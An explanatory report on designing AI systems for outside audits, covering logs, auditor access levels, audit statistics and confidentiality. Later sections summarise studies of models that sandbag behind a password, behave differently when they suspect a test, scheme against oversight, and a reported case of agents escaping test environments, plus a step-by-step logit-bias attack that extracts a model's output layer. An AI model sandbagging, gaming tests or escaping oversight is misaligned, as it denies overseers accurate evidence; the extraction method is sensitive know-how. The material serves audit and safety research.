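# Building AI Systems That Can Be Audited: Logs, Auditor APIs and Confidentiality

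## What an auditor needs from an AI system, and why it must be built in early

An AI audit examines an AI system, and often the company behind it, against stated questions or standards. The name and much of the vocabulary come from finance, where outside accountants check a firm's books and publish an opinion that investors can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) similarly describes an audit as a qualified party reviewing an organization's records, technology and claims, and giving assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets applicable standards. Companies also audit themselves, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that they rarely share the results and that outsiders do not regard such audits as independent.

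An auditor is an outside person or body. "Evaluator" and "assessor" usually mean the same thing. The audited company is the developer or deployer whose system the auditor examines. It becomes the auditor's client when it pays for the work.

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the company lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees only outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next pieces of text). White-box access lets the auditor inspect and change the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour). Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including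 documents, source code, training data, staff and the company's own test results. In practice, most auditors have worked from outputs. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies, only one of which had inspected source code.

Besides access, an auditor needs the relevant records to exist. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain "accurate and relevant auditable artefacts" to answer concrete questions about a system. An artefact here is any piece of evidence, from a design document that changes once a year to a trace that the running system leaves every second. By this definition, a system can be auditable for some questions and not for others. One line in a document can answer "Who created this model?", but answering "Which measures against bias did the developers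 take along the way?" requires records kept throughout development.

Auditability is also different from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. Verma and colleagues treat the two as separate properties, though explainability helps an audit. Nobody can fully explain a large neural network, yet an auditor can establish which version was running on a given day if the company recorded it. A simple scoring rule may be easy to understand, but it is hard to audit if the company has changed it six times and kept only the latest version.

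### A complaint at a bank

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical retail bank that deploys an assistant, BankGPT, to answer customers' questions about mortgages. Human loan officers still make the lending decisions. The bank buys a language model from a provider and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on old customer-service transcripts and its own mortgage policies. Engineers write prompt templates, choose settings for the length and variety of the answers, connect the model to the catalogue of current rates and eligibility rules, and add guardrails against inappropriate content. They release the assistant behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on for only some web and mobile users, and keep updating it.

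Months later, a loan officer passes on a complaint from a customer who followed the assistant's guidance. The bank's underwriters had found the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. To determine whether the assistant behaved within its intended scope, the compliance team needs to know which model version, prompt template, settings and feature flag state were live in that channel at the time, who approved the deployment, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. No single person at the bank can answer all of this because the information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files, release software logs and email threads, as Ojewale and colleagues write is the case in many real deployments.

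### One question on its way through the stack

Tracing the customer's question through the serving stack (everything between a user's request and the reply) makes the reason clearer. Suppose the customer uses the mobile app to ask which mortgage would suit an income that varies from month to month.

The question first reaches a gateway, the server that checks who is calling and passes the call on. At this point the system can log the time, the account and the state of the feature flag. Once an engineer changes the flag, its earlier value is lost unless it was logged or the flag software keeps a history.

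The bank's software then assembles the text the model will read. It puts a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer does not see) before the question, and adds the earlier conversation and perhaps some passages of mortgage policy. This layer can change within days. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that on April 16, 2026 the company, which makes the Claude models, added a line to its programming tool's system prompt telling the model to keep answers short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. For about two weeks that spring, a caching bug also removed the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions. Neither fault affected Anthropic's API, the programming interface through which other software calls the model, so an auditor who tested only the API would have missed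 both.

A router chooses which server, or which of several models, handles a request. In August 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error sent 0.8% of the requests for one model to misconfigured servers, and 16% in the worst hour. At 0.8%, a hundred independent test requests have about a 45% chance of all missing the misconfigured servers. The reply doesn't show which server or model the router chose, so that information is lost unless software records it when the choice is made.

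The model itself produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a decoder then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the complete output as

Y = D_λ(P_θ(· | S), R)

S is the state of the system, which supplies the text the model reads, and θ is the model's weights. P_θ gives the probabilities, D_λ is the decoding procedure with settings λ, and R is the state of the random-number generator. If all of these and the numerical environment are fixed, the system produces the same output again. For an exact replay, the bank would have had to keep everything in the formula.

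The numerical environment is hard to reproduce. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that the same prompt can yield different completions only because the other requests in its batch were different. Hardware and software versions also matter, and longer outputs vary more, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports from earlier studies. Specialised code can make outputs identical to the last bit, but the provider has to run it. A customer of a hosted model usually cannot get identical outputs by fixing the random seed. Providers may also change a model without changing its name, so auditors ask for a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model and its configuration. Even a provider can fail to reproduce a fault. One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 sometimes excluded the most probable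 token, and whether this happened depended on factors such as whether debugging tools were on. The company could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, one of the models it suspected was affected, and withdrew the related change there as a precaution.

Filters check the question going into the model and the answer coming out, and they produce scores and verdicts that the customer never sees. From outside, a refusal by a filter can look exactly like a refusal by the model. Casper and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of black-box audits, because the auditor cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system.

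The assistant may also call tools, in this case the catalogue of rates, and feed the result back into the model. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording tool outputs for replay, because the same call returns a different result once the data have changed. If the bank overwrites its catalogue every morning, the catalogue no longer shows the rate on which the assistant based its advice the day before.

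The log contains only what the engineers decided to record, and only for as long as someone decided to keep it. The provider of the base model has logs too, but the bank should not count on them. OpenAI's API documentation gives a default limit of 30 days for its abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement under which the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Under any of these policies, the provider probably won't have a copy when a complaint arrives months later.

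### What the bank can and cannot rebuild

Some of the compliance team's questions can still be answered. If the engineers archived each fine-tuned model, they can load the old weights. Prompt templates may be in version control, software that keeps dated copies of every past version of a file. The approvals are in someone's email. Collecting all this is slow but possible.

Other evidence existed only while the request was running: the router's choice, the filter scores, the rate that the catalogue returned, and the state of the random-number generator. If nobody recorded it then, it is lost. The same is true of the conversation, unless the customer took a screenshot.

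The bank could still rerun a similar question 500 times with the old weights, prompt and settings, and count how often the assistant suggests the unsuitable mortgage. If it did so 200 times, the bank would know that the assistant was prone to bad advice, but not what the customer who complained had read on the screen. Even if the mortgage never came up, the assistant could still have suggested it to the customer, because the original request may have carried a different context or gone to a different server.

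Source code does not make up for missing records either. X, the social media platform, has published much of the code that selects posts for its users, about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer traced it backwards from the timeline that users see and found 13 places where the code depends on models, services, label lists or configuration values that the release does not contain. One factor, which lowers the rank of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, has a default of 0.75 in the code, but X's production settings may override it, so an auditor can see how the factor is used without knowing its actual value. The bank never recorded the evidence, whereas X presumably has its configuration values but did not publish them. The definition from Waltersdorfer and colleagues covers both failures because it depends on what the auditor can obtain.

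Developers can prevent failures like the bank's by building audit hooks into the stack before launch. An audit hook is a point where the system records evidence or an auditor can retrieve it. An auditor-facing API lets the auditor query the model, its internals or its records under set permissions. It consists of endpoints, which are addresses that each accept a defined kind of request. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) lists the material for an audit: saved model versions, logged inputs and outputs, and random seeds where the results depend on chance. If engineers add a hook after the complaint, it will help only with later complaints.

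Timing also affects bargaining power. The law firm Pinsent Masons advises financial companies to treat auditability as a core requirement when they approach the market, and points out that a buyer of an existing system has less influence over its design than one who commissions a new system. The bank is in both positions. It can add hooks to its own prompts, flags and catalogue connection at any time, but it depends on the contract for anything inside the provider's servers, so it should ask for what auditors will need there before it signs.

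Waltersdorfer and colleagues say that developers should not collect everything they could. Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy system to produce millions of records, and Poretschkin and colleagues add that measures for auditability may make a system more vulnerable to attack. The designer therefore has to guess which questions will come up. The bank could have foreseen that a customer would eventually dispute some advice, though not this particular complaint. Ojewale and colleagues also concede that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their cause, so the bank would still have to interview staff and analyse its logs.

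### Three sets of secrets

Every hook also gives access to something that someone wants to keep private. For the audited company, this includes its weights, training methods and training data. Much of this is a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Some of it is sensitive because published details of safeguards could help attackers break them, as Brundage and colleagues note. The usual legal tool is a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which the recipient of information promises not to pass it on or use it for other purposes. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for example, that a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. In the bank's case, both the bank and the provider of the base model have such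 secrets, and the provider may have no obligations to the bank's auditor.

Users need their conversations kept private. People who ask about mortgages disclose incomes, debts and divorces, and the record that would settle one customer's complaint is stored among thousands of others that the auditor has no reason to see. Privacy can hinder an investigation even without an auditor. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's privacy controls kept its engineers from looking at the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. A business that chooses zero retention, often with good reason, gives up this evidence altogether. OpenAI is now previewing a system that would pass on a narrow safety signal without exposing the content. That may help to catch misuse, but the bank could not use it to find out what its assistant recommended.

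An auditor needs to keep its unpublished tests confidential. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the test cases can adjust the model's outputs on exactly those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. This is difficult because an auditor who sends test questions through the company's API leaves them in the company's logs, and more complete logs capture more of the test.

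## Deciding what access each audit question requires

Before an auditor can test a worry such as "the assistant may be unfair", someone has to turn it into a claim that evidence could show to be false, for instance that BankGPT recommends its riskiest mortgage to men and women at rates no more than five percentage points apart. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, proposes building whole audits this way in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), with the auditor verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. For each claim, the designer can then look for the least access that would give an auditor a fair chance of showing it false. An audit should not depend on luck, and a single lucky prompt through the public interface can expose almost anything.

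The table shows what access each of eight common audit questions requires. Its entries about the model itself draw on Casper and colleagues, who list the testing techniques that each kind of access allows.

| Audit question | Claim under test (example) | Least access | Hook to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system treat groups unequally? | Recommendation rates for two groups differ by at most five points | Black-box | Query endpoint on a fixed snapshot, with a quota of thousands of queries |
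| How often does it give harmful answers? | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary questions get one | Black-box, plus examples of real questions | The same endpoint with the live filters on; a sample of logged questions without personal details |
| Does the model have a dangerous ability that it does not show? | Even a determined user cannot get working instructions | Fine-tuning, and a version without refusal training | Fine-tuning endpoint; endpoint for the version with fewer safeguards |
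| How strong are the filters? | The filters stop 99% of a stated kind of attack | Grey-box | A switch for each filter; filter scores in the reply |
| Does the model behave better when it recognises a test? | It behaves the same in tests and in use | Chain of thought, then activations | Endpoint that returns the raw reasoning and accepts edited reasoning; reading and steering of activations |
| What caused one incident? | The company's account of it | Outside-the-box | Log of the individual request; archived snapshot; interviews |
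| Does the company follow its stated procedure? | Every release had a sign-off before launch | Outside-the-box | Dated approvals that the auditor can compare with the release log; interviews |
| Did certain material stay out of the training data? | No customer's account number is in it | Outside-the-box | Search endpoint over the training data; records of what the developers removed |

The bank's contract with the provider would have to include access to fine-tuning, raw reasoning and activations (the internal values a model computes as it processes text), among other things.

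### What queries can settle

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from the first kind of hook, a plain query endpoint. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access and that it often strikes the best balance. They compare it with access to the training data, to the training procedure, and to the model's "skeleton", meaning its architecture and how its components connect, without the weights. None of these three determines how the finished system behaves, so an auditor can see what users will get only from the trained model. Developers can train many models from the same data or by the same procedure, and the results can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness.

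Cen and Alur do think the other material can provide leads. Around 2017, a formula behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had read the formula could have asked the company to justify it, but would still have needed access to the running system to measure how much more angry content users saw.

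Auditors can also query a system before launch, without seeing its weights or source code, and can test situations that have not yet arisen. They can run the same test on next year's model even if its architecture is entirely different.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. They write the requirement as a function g of the system f, so that f complies when g(f) ≤ 0. For the bank's claim,

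g(f) = |p_men − p_women| − 0.05

where p_men and p_women are the rates at which the assistant recommends the riskiest mortgage to each group. The auditor must also choose a presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance, the null hypothesis is g(f) ≤ 0, and it stands until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the null hypothesis is g(f) > 0 and the company bears the burden of proof.

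Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 questions from each group, and the assistant recommends the riskiest mortgage to 30% of the men and 38% of the women. The gap is three points over the limit, but its standard error is about 2.1 points, so the auditor cannot reject compliance at the usual 5% level. The bank could not prove compliance with these figures either, so whichever side bears the burden of proof would lose. With 2,000 questions from each group and the same rates, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points, and the auditor could reject compliance. The auditor therefore needed a larger quota rather than access to the weights.

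The presumption also affects how much a company wants to share. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's rules call for enough historical data to be "statistically significant" without naming a null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that employers do best by releasing as little data as they can if they are presumed compliant, but have a reason to release enough to convince the auditor if they are presumed noncompliant. Anyone negotiating access would therefore do well to agree on the presumption before discussing the amount of data.

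Estimating the harm rate works similarly. If 3,000 randomly chosen questions produce no harmful answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate for questions of that kind is below 1 in 1,000. A query quota should allow more than one such test. Cen and Alur warn that reusing data across audits invalidates the basic statistical guarantees, and that repeated testing on fresh data introduces other errors. An auditor who makes twenty comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about one false alarm. Cen and Alur also note that auditors learn more from a given number of queries when they choose each one based on earlier answers, which requires an endpoint that accepts queries one after another and not only in a single batch.

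### What queries miss

People who want harmful answers choose their questions deliberately. Casper and colleagues (2024) concluded that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, largely because no finite number of queries can establish that a failure never happens. There are too many possible inputs to search by trial and error. Gradients show how a small change to the input would change the output, so an auditor who has them can search much more systematically.

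They argue that this holds even for a system that the public will only ever query. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading closed models of the time, by using white-box methods on open models and then trying the attacks on the closed ones. The argument also covers sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor can test for it by asking questions as a conservative and then as a liberal. Showing that the model's internal state carries no trace of the user's politics would be much stronger evidence that it cannot pander in this way than finding no pandering in such a test.

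The two positions are closer than they look. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice, and that they do not necessarily show whether the system went wrong in one particular case. They would then add log-probabilities or other information. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful. Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of claim each has in mind. Claims about fairness or typical harm concern averages, which sampling estimates well, whereas claims about dangerous abilities concern the worst case. Cen and Alur's notation covers these too:

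g(f) = max ℓ(f(x), x) − η, taken over all inputs x in a set S

Here ℓ measures how harmful an output is and η is the limit. A single output over the limit disproves the claim, but proving it by queries alone would require trying every input in S. A company that must prove a worst-case claim therefore cannot do so with black-box tests, which gives it a reason of its own to offer auditors more access.

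### Experiments with deeper access

Later experiments give some idea of how much deeper access adds. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to suppress hazardous biological knowledge. With one further model from earlier work, this gave them 65 versions. They attacked each version with five methods that changed only the input and six that tampered with the model's activations or weights. They measured each attack's success by the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of the suppressed knowledge.

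The original model scored 70%. The method with the best overall result lowered the score to 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. The best input attack raised it to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An auditor relying on the input attacks would have reported that the knowledge was gone. Two of the five input attacks used gradients, so an auditor with only a query endpoint could have run only the other three.

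Fine-tuning was especially effective. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The team then ran a proprietary attack from the UK government's AI Security Institute that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

These results come from a single small model, and larger ones may behave differently. Fine-tuning directly tests what an attacker could do if anyone can download the weights. When users can only send prompts, recovering knowledge through fine-tuning shows that the model still contains it, but not that any prompt would bring it out. Che and colleagues treat the result as a cautious estimate of the worst case, which seems right for decisions about release but too pessimistic about what customers will encounter.

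*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder case, a model that deliberately underperforms on tests. One team prepared five models based on Llama-3.3-70B and trained two of them to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not hide their abilities, but could have odd habits meant to confuse investigators, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the two that were underperforming on purpose.

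In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, judging one of the two dishonest models to be honest and all three honest models to be dishonest. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They classified two of the five correctly.

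So even white-box access was not enough to win the game. The narrower but more useful result is that training a model on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of both models that were hiding their ability. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Fine-tuning is therefore good evidence of what a model can do, but not of whether it was hiding that ability. This is why the third row of the table is about ability. An auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release usually does not need to know whether it was hiding anything.

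Taylor and colleagues had only ten models and a single team of investigators, so they could not calculate error rates. The ten included models from an easier trial round, in which black-box methods mostly worked. Their setup also resembles a case where a malicious developer trains a model to fool auditors, and a model that started sandbagging by accident might be easier to catch.

*AuditBench* (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify hidden behaviours planted in 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours. The agent questioned each model over many turns, using different sets of tools. It succeeded most often with black-box tools in which a second model wrote a wide variety of prompts, and less often with tools that read or altered the model's internals. For behaviours that surface in conversation, asking many different questions may therefore be more useful than examining the internals.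 However, the result applies to the tools of early 2026, and an auditor with white-box access can use the black-box tools too.

Recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and an auditor cannot fix this by asking more questions. This weakens Cen and Alur's case for queries, which rests partly on the idea that an AI system, unlike a panel of human recruiters, cannot behave differently for the auditor. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment that an auditor limited to queries could not run, in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

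Reading the chain of thought helps auditors detect that a model suspects a test only when the model writes its suspicion down. Apollo Research reports that probes of the activations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found unspoken awareness of testing in 6.5% of cases, about eight times the 0.8% in which the model mentioned it. Anthropic made that measurement itself, and an outsider without access to activations cannot check it. Apollo wants evaluators to have such access by default whenever there is reason to suspect sandbagging or awareness of testing. Apollo would benefit because it does this kind of work, but its argument is sound for claims about deception. The argument is weaker for the bank's fairness test because questions about mortgages look like everyday traffic, especially if the auditor adapts them from real ones.

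### Access levels and the time to use them

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into three levels. Each level specifies how much access evaluators have to the model, how much information they receive about it and how long they have to work, and each includes everything in the level before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
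|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, including to versions from during training and versions without safety training; raw chain of thought; filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, the model's tools, statements about internal test results, design and performance of the filters | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Adds fine-tuning on the auditor's data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Adds tool configurations, sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
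| 3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards an objective the auditor defines, direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest level 1 access for minor updates and low-risk models, level 2 for significant jumps in ability, and level 3 when a decision to release depends on the results. They consider level 2 clearly feasible for the leading companies. In January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

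They label level 1 "black-box", although it includes raw reasoning and versions without safety training, which ordinary customers do not get. They classify fine-tuning as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues' table excludes it from ordinary grey-box access. A contract for "grey-box access" could leave the auditor without the tool that worked best in the experiments, so listing the permitted operations by name is safer.

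Each level also bundles several kinds of access, and most questions do not need all of them. The bank's fairness test needs very little from level 1 except a large quota. Investigating an incident takes a lot of information but perhaps no access to the model. Charnock and colleagues allow for a company to offer more of one kind of access than another. To some extent, the company can also substitute one kind for another. For example, log-probabilities give more precise estimates from fewer samples, which partly makes up for a short testing period. But a complete description of the training data will not help much in finding a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) if the auditor cannot look inside the model.

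Providers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they will meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues say "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. They match these standards to their access levels 1, 2 and 3, though they acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways. The Code is more specific about time, with a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. According to Apollo Research, the Code counts chain of thought, activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) as adequate access for a company's own evaluators, where appropriate. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company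 can show that the outsiders don't need it.

AEF-1 is a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. It requires enough technical access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the access required depends on the question, as in the table at the start of this section. It also recommends giving evaluators system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities where these are relevant, and letting them fine-tune the model if users can. Charnock and colleagues object that neither the Code nor AEF-1 specifies when an auditor needs which method. A company and its auditor therefore still have to decide this for each claim.

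In 2025, outside evaluators had much less time than they needed. They got about one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually apply existing benchmarks and basic prompting, but rarely have time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. The first phase of the sandbagging game took 160 person-hours, a working week for four people, not counting preparation, and the investigators got four of the five models wrong. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, also describes outside evaluators as lacking the time and access they need. During a longer audit, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the version the auditor tested differs from the one the public gets.

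### Questions no endpoint can answer

More time with the model would not help an auditor test claims about the company. In 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It calls for evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

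Part of the argument is that companies use new models internally long before releasing them, and a misaligned model could do serious harm in that period, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Another part is that many risks depend on the procedures around a model. An auditor may need to know whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs, and how staff respond to alarms.

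Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control over it or its successors. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that someone would notice if the model reasoned about it. Only the claim about testing resembles an ordinary evaluation, and models that recognise tests make even that claim harder to support.

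The claim about internal use is the best example of why an endpoint is not enough. A single log entry could prove the claim false, but an endpoint that searches the logs covers only what the company connected to it. If one team ran the model on a server that never wrote to the log, the search would miss that use. To discover the gap, the auditor has to find out which teams run the model and where, by talking to engineers and comparing the log with other records. An outsider can do some of this through interviews, but someone who works at the company for months is much more likely to hear about the server.

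Developers may not want to publish the details of their training runs. Apollo Research says an independent reviewer can examine the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. It concedes that developers know their own training runs far better than an outsider can, but thinks specialists who work across several companies can build expertise in detecting scheming, which a single developer has little commercial reason to do. The public then has to trust the reviewer's judgement without seeing the evidence, so the reviewer's independence matters more than in a test that others can repeat.

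It is not yet known whether embedding outside evaluators in an AI company works. In November 2026 Apollo announced a four-month pilot with six of its people inside OpenAI. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

Most deployers will never host such a team, but they face the same problem on a smaller scale. The bank's records can show that a manager approved the release of BankGPT on a Friday afternoon, but the auditor has to ask whether the manager had read the test results first.

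## What each kind of access can reveal

A careless employee of the auditor, or a thief with the auditor's password, can do anything with a system that the auditor can. Once a designer knows which access each claim requires, the next step is to work out what that access could reveal, who would want that information, and how many queries it would take to get it.

The provider loses money if a commercial secret leaks, such as how BankGPT's provider selects its training data. Leaking safety-sensitive information, such as the wording that gets past a filter on weapons questions, may harm people who have never used the model. In the table, "private" means information that belongs to users, such as their conversations.

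| Feature | Secret at risk | What a leak takes | Who would gain | Kind of secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain outputs | The model's abilities, which others can copy by training on its answers | Hundreds of thousands to millions of answers in most reported cases | Competitors | Mainly commercial |
| Log-probabilities | Width and output layer; hidden prompts | Millions of queries through the public APIs of early 2024; a few thousand if each reply covers every token | Competitors | Commercial |
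| Raw chain of thought | How the model reasons | Probably fewer answers than plain outputs | Competitors | Commercial and safety-sensitive |
| Filter scores and thresholds | Ways around the filters | One document, or repeated queries with small changes | People seeking harmful help | Safety-sensitive |
| Activations | Details of the input; parts of the model itself | One reading for an input, thousands for a layer | Competitors; anyone curious about users | Commercial and private |
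| Fine-tuning | Abilities that the safeguards hold back | As few as about a hundred training examples | People seeking harmful help | Safety-sensitive |
| System prompt | The deployer's instructions and policies | One copy | Competitors; attackers, if it lists safety rules | Mainly commercial |
| Training-data details | Sources, proportions and methods | One document | Competitors; copyright holders | Mainly commercial |
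| Logs | Conversations, passwords, business plans | One record | Fraudsters, rivals of the users | Private |

A limit on the number of queries protects only information that takes many queries to extract. It can stop an auditor from copying a model's abilities, but not from memorising a filter threshold after reading it once. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies may also unintentionally carry what they learned at one to the next, which a query limit cannot prevent.

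Disclosing a single log record can do a lot of damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes requests that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek passed on to Claude, probably without telling the customers who had written them. Some exposed live credentials for a Russian government database, and others contained the full specifications of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme.

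Log-probabilities can also reveal what the model has read. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an attacker who infers a hidden prompt from the log-probabilities of a fixed set of tokens at each step of the answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found traces of input details that were not part of the question. Some could be detected at better than chance from just the top 20 scores, with as few as 100 data points. If the bank removes names and incomes from logged conversations before an audit, it should also remove any log-probabilities that the model computed from the original text.

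### How researchers extracted an output layer

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known leak through log-probabilities. The attack used API answers to recover the hidden width of five OpenAI models and the entire output layer of two of them. The width is the number of values that represent the model's state just before it outputs a token, and it gives a rough idea of the model's total size.

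The attack works because the last step in a language model is a multiplication. The model takes a list g of h values, called the hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W · g

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, while the open Llama models had hidden states with widths between 4,096 and 8,192. A list of 100,000 scores, one per token, can vary in only h independent ways, where h is the width of the hidden state.

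In a tiny model with three tokens and a width of two, each answer is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the answers lie on one plane. After seeing two answers that point in different directions, an observer can write every later answer as a combination of those two.

An attacker who can see all the scores sends random prompts and counts how many of the answers are independent. The count rises with each prompt until it reaches h, the model's width. Rounding errors blur the result, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which ranks by strength the directions in which the answers vary. The strength drops sharply after the last real direction. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The same calculation yields the output layer, W, in a scrambled form, W · G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. The attacker cannot unscramble it from the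 answers alone.

OpenAI's API did not return all the scores. It returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to block unwanted words. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice, R. For each lifted token i, the reported log-probabilities y then gave the difference between the original scores:

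z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

They could rebuild the whole list of scores, up to a constant, by working through the vocabulary four tokens at a time. Finding the width cost $1 for ada and $2 for babbage, two older models, and $200 and $800 for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It took up to 2 million queries for ada and up to 40 million for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finding the output layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. The team estimated that it would cost $2,000 and $8,000 for the GPT-3.5 versions, but did not try.

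### What the companies changed

The team told the affected companies before publishing. According to its web page for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Google changed its API first and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user reported on OpenAI's developer forum that a bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the returned log-probabilities. An attacker could therefore no longer use it to reveal hidden tokens. Google later restricted access further. A forum reply to J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, says that the Gemini 3 models intentionally return no log-probabilities. OpenAI still offers the bias setting on some models, according to its help page.

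According to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), major models no longer accept the queries that the original attack relied on. Other attacks are still possible where an API accepts token biases. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can do without log-probabilities by finding how much bias makes the model choose each token. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per token score, about fifteen times as many as the attack they used on OpenAI's models.

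In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) extracted the output layer of a small model from its chosen tokens alone, again in scrambled form. They also found that rounding when the bias is added can reveal the absolute scores, whereas earlier attacks recovered only the differences between scores. A provider can prevent this second leak by subtracting the highest score from all the others before adding the bias.

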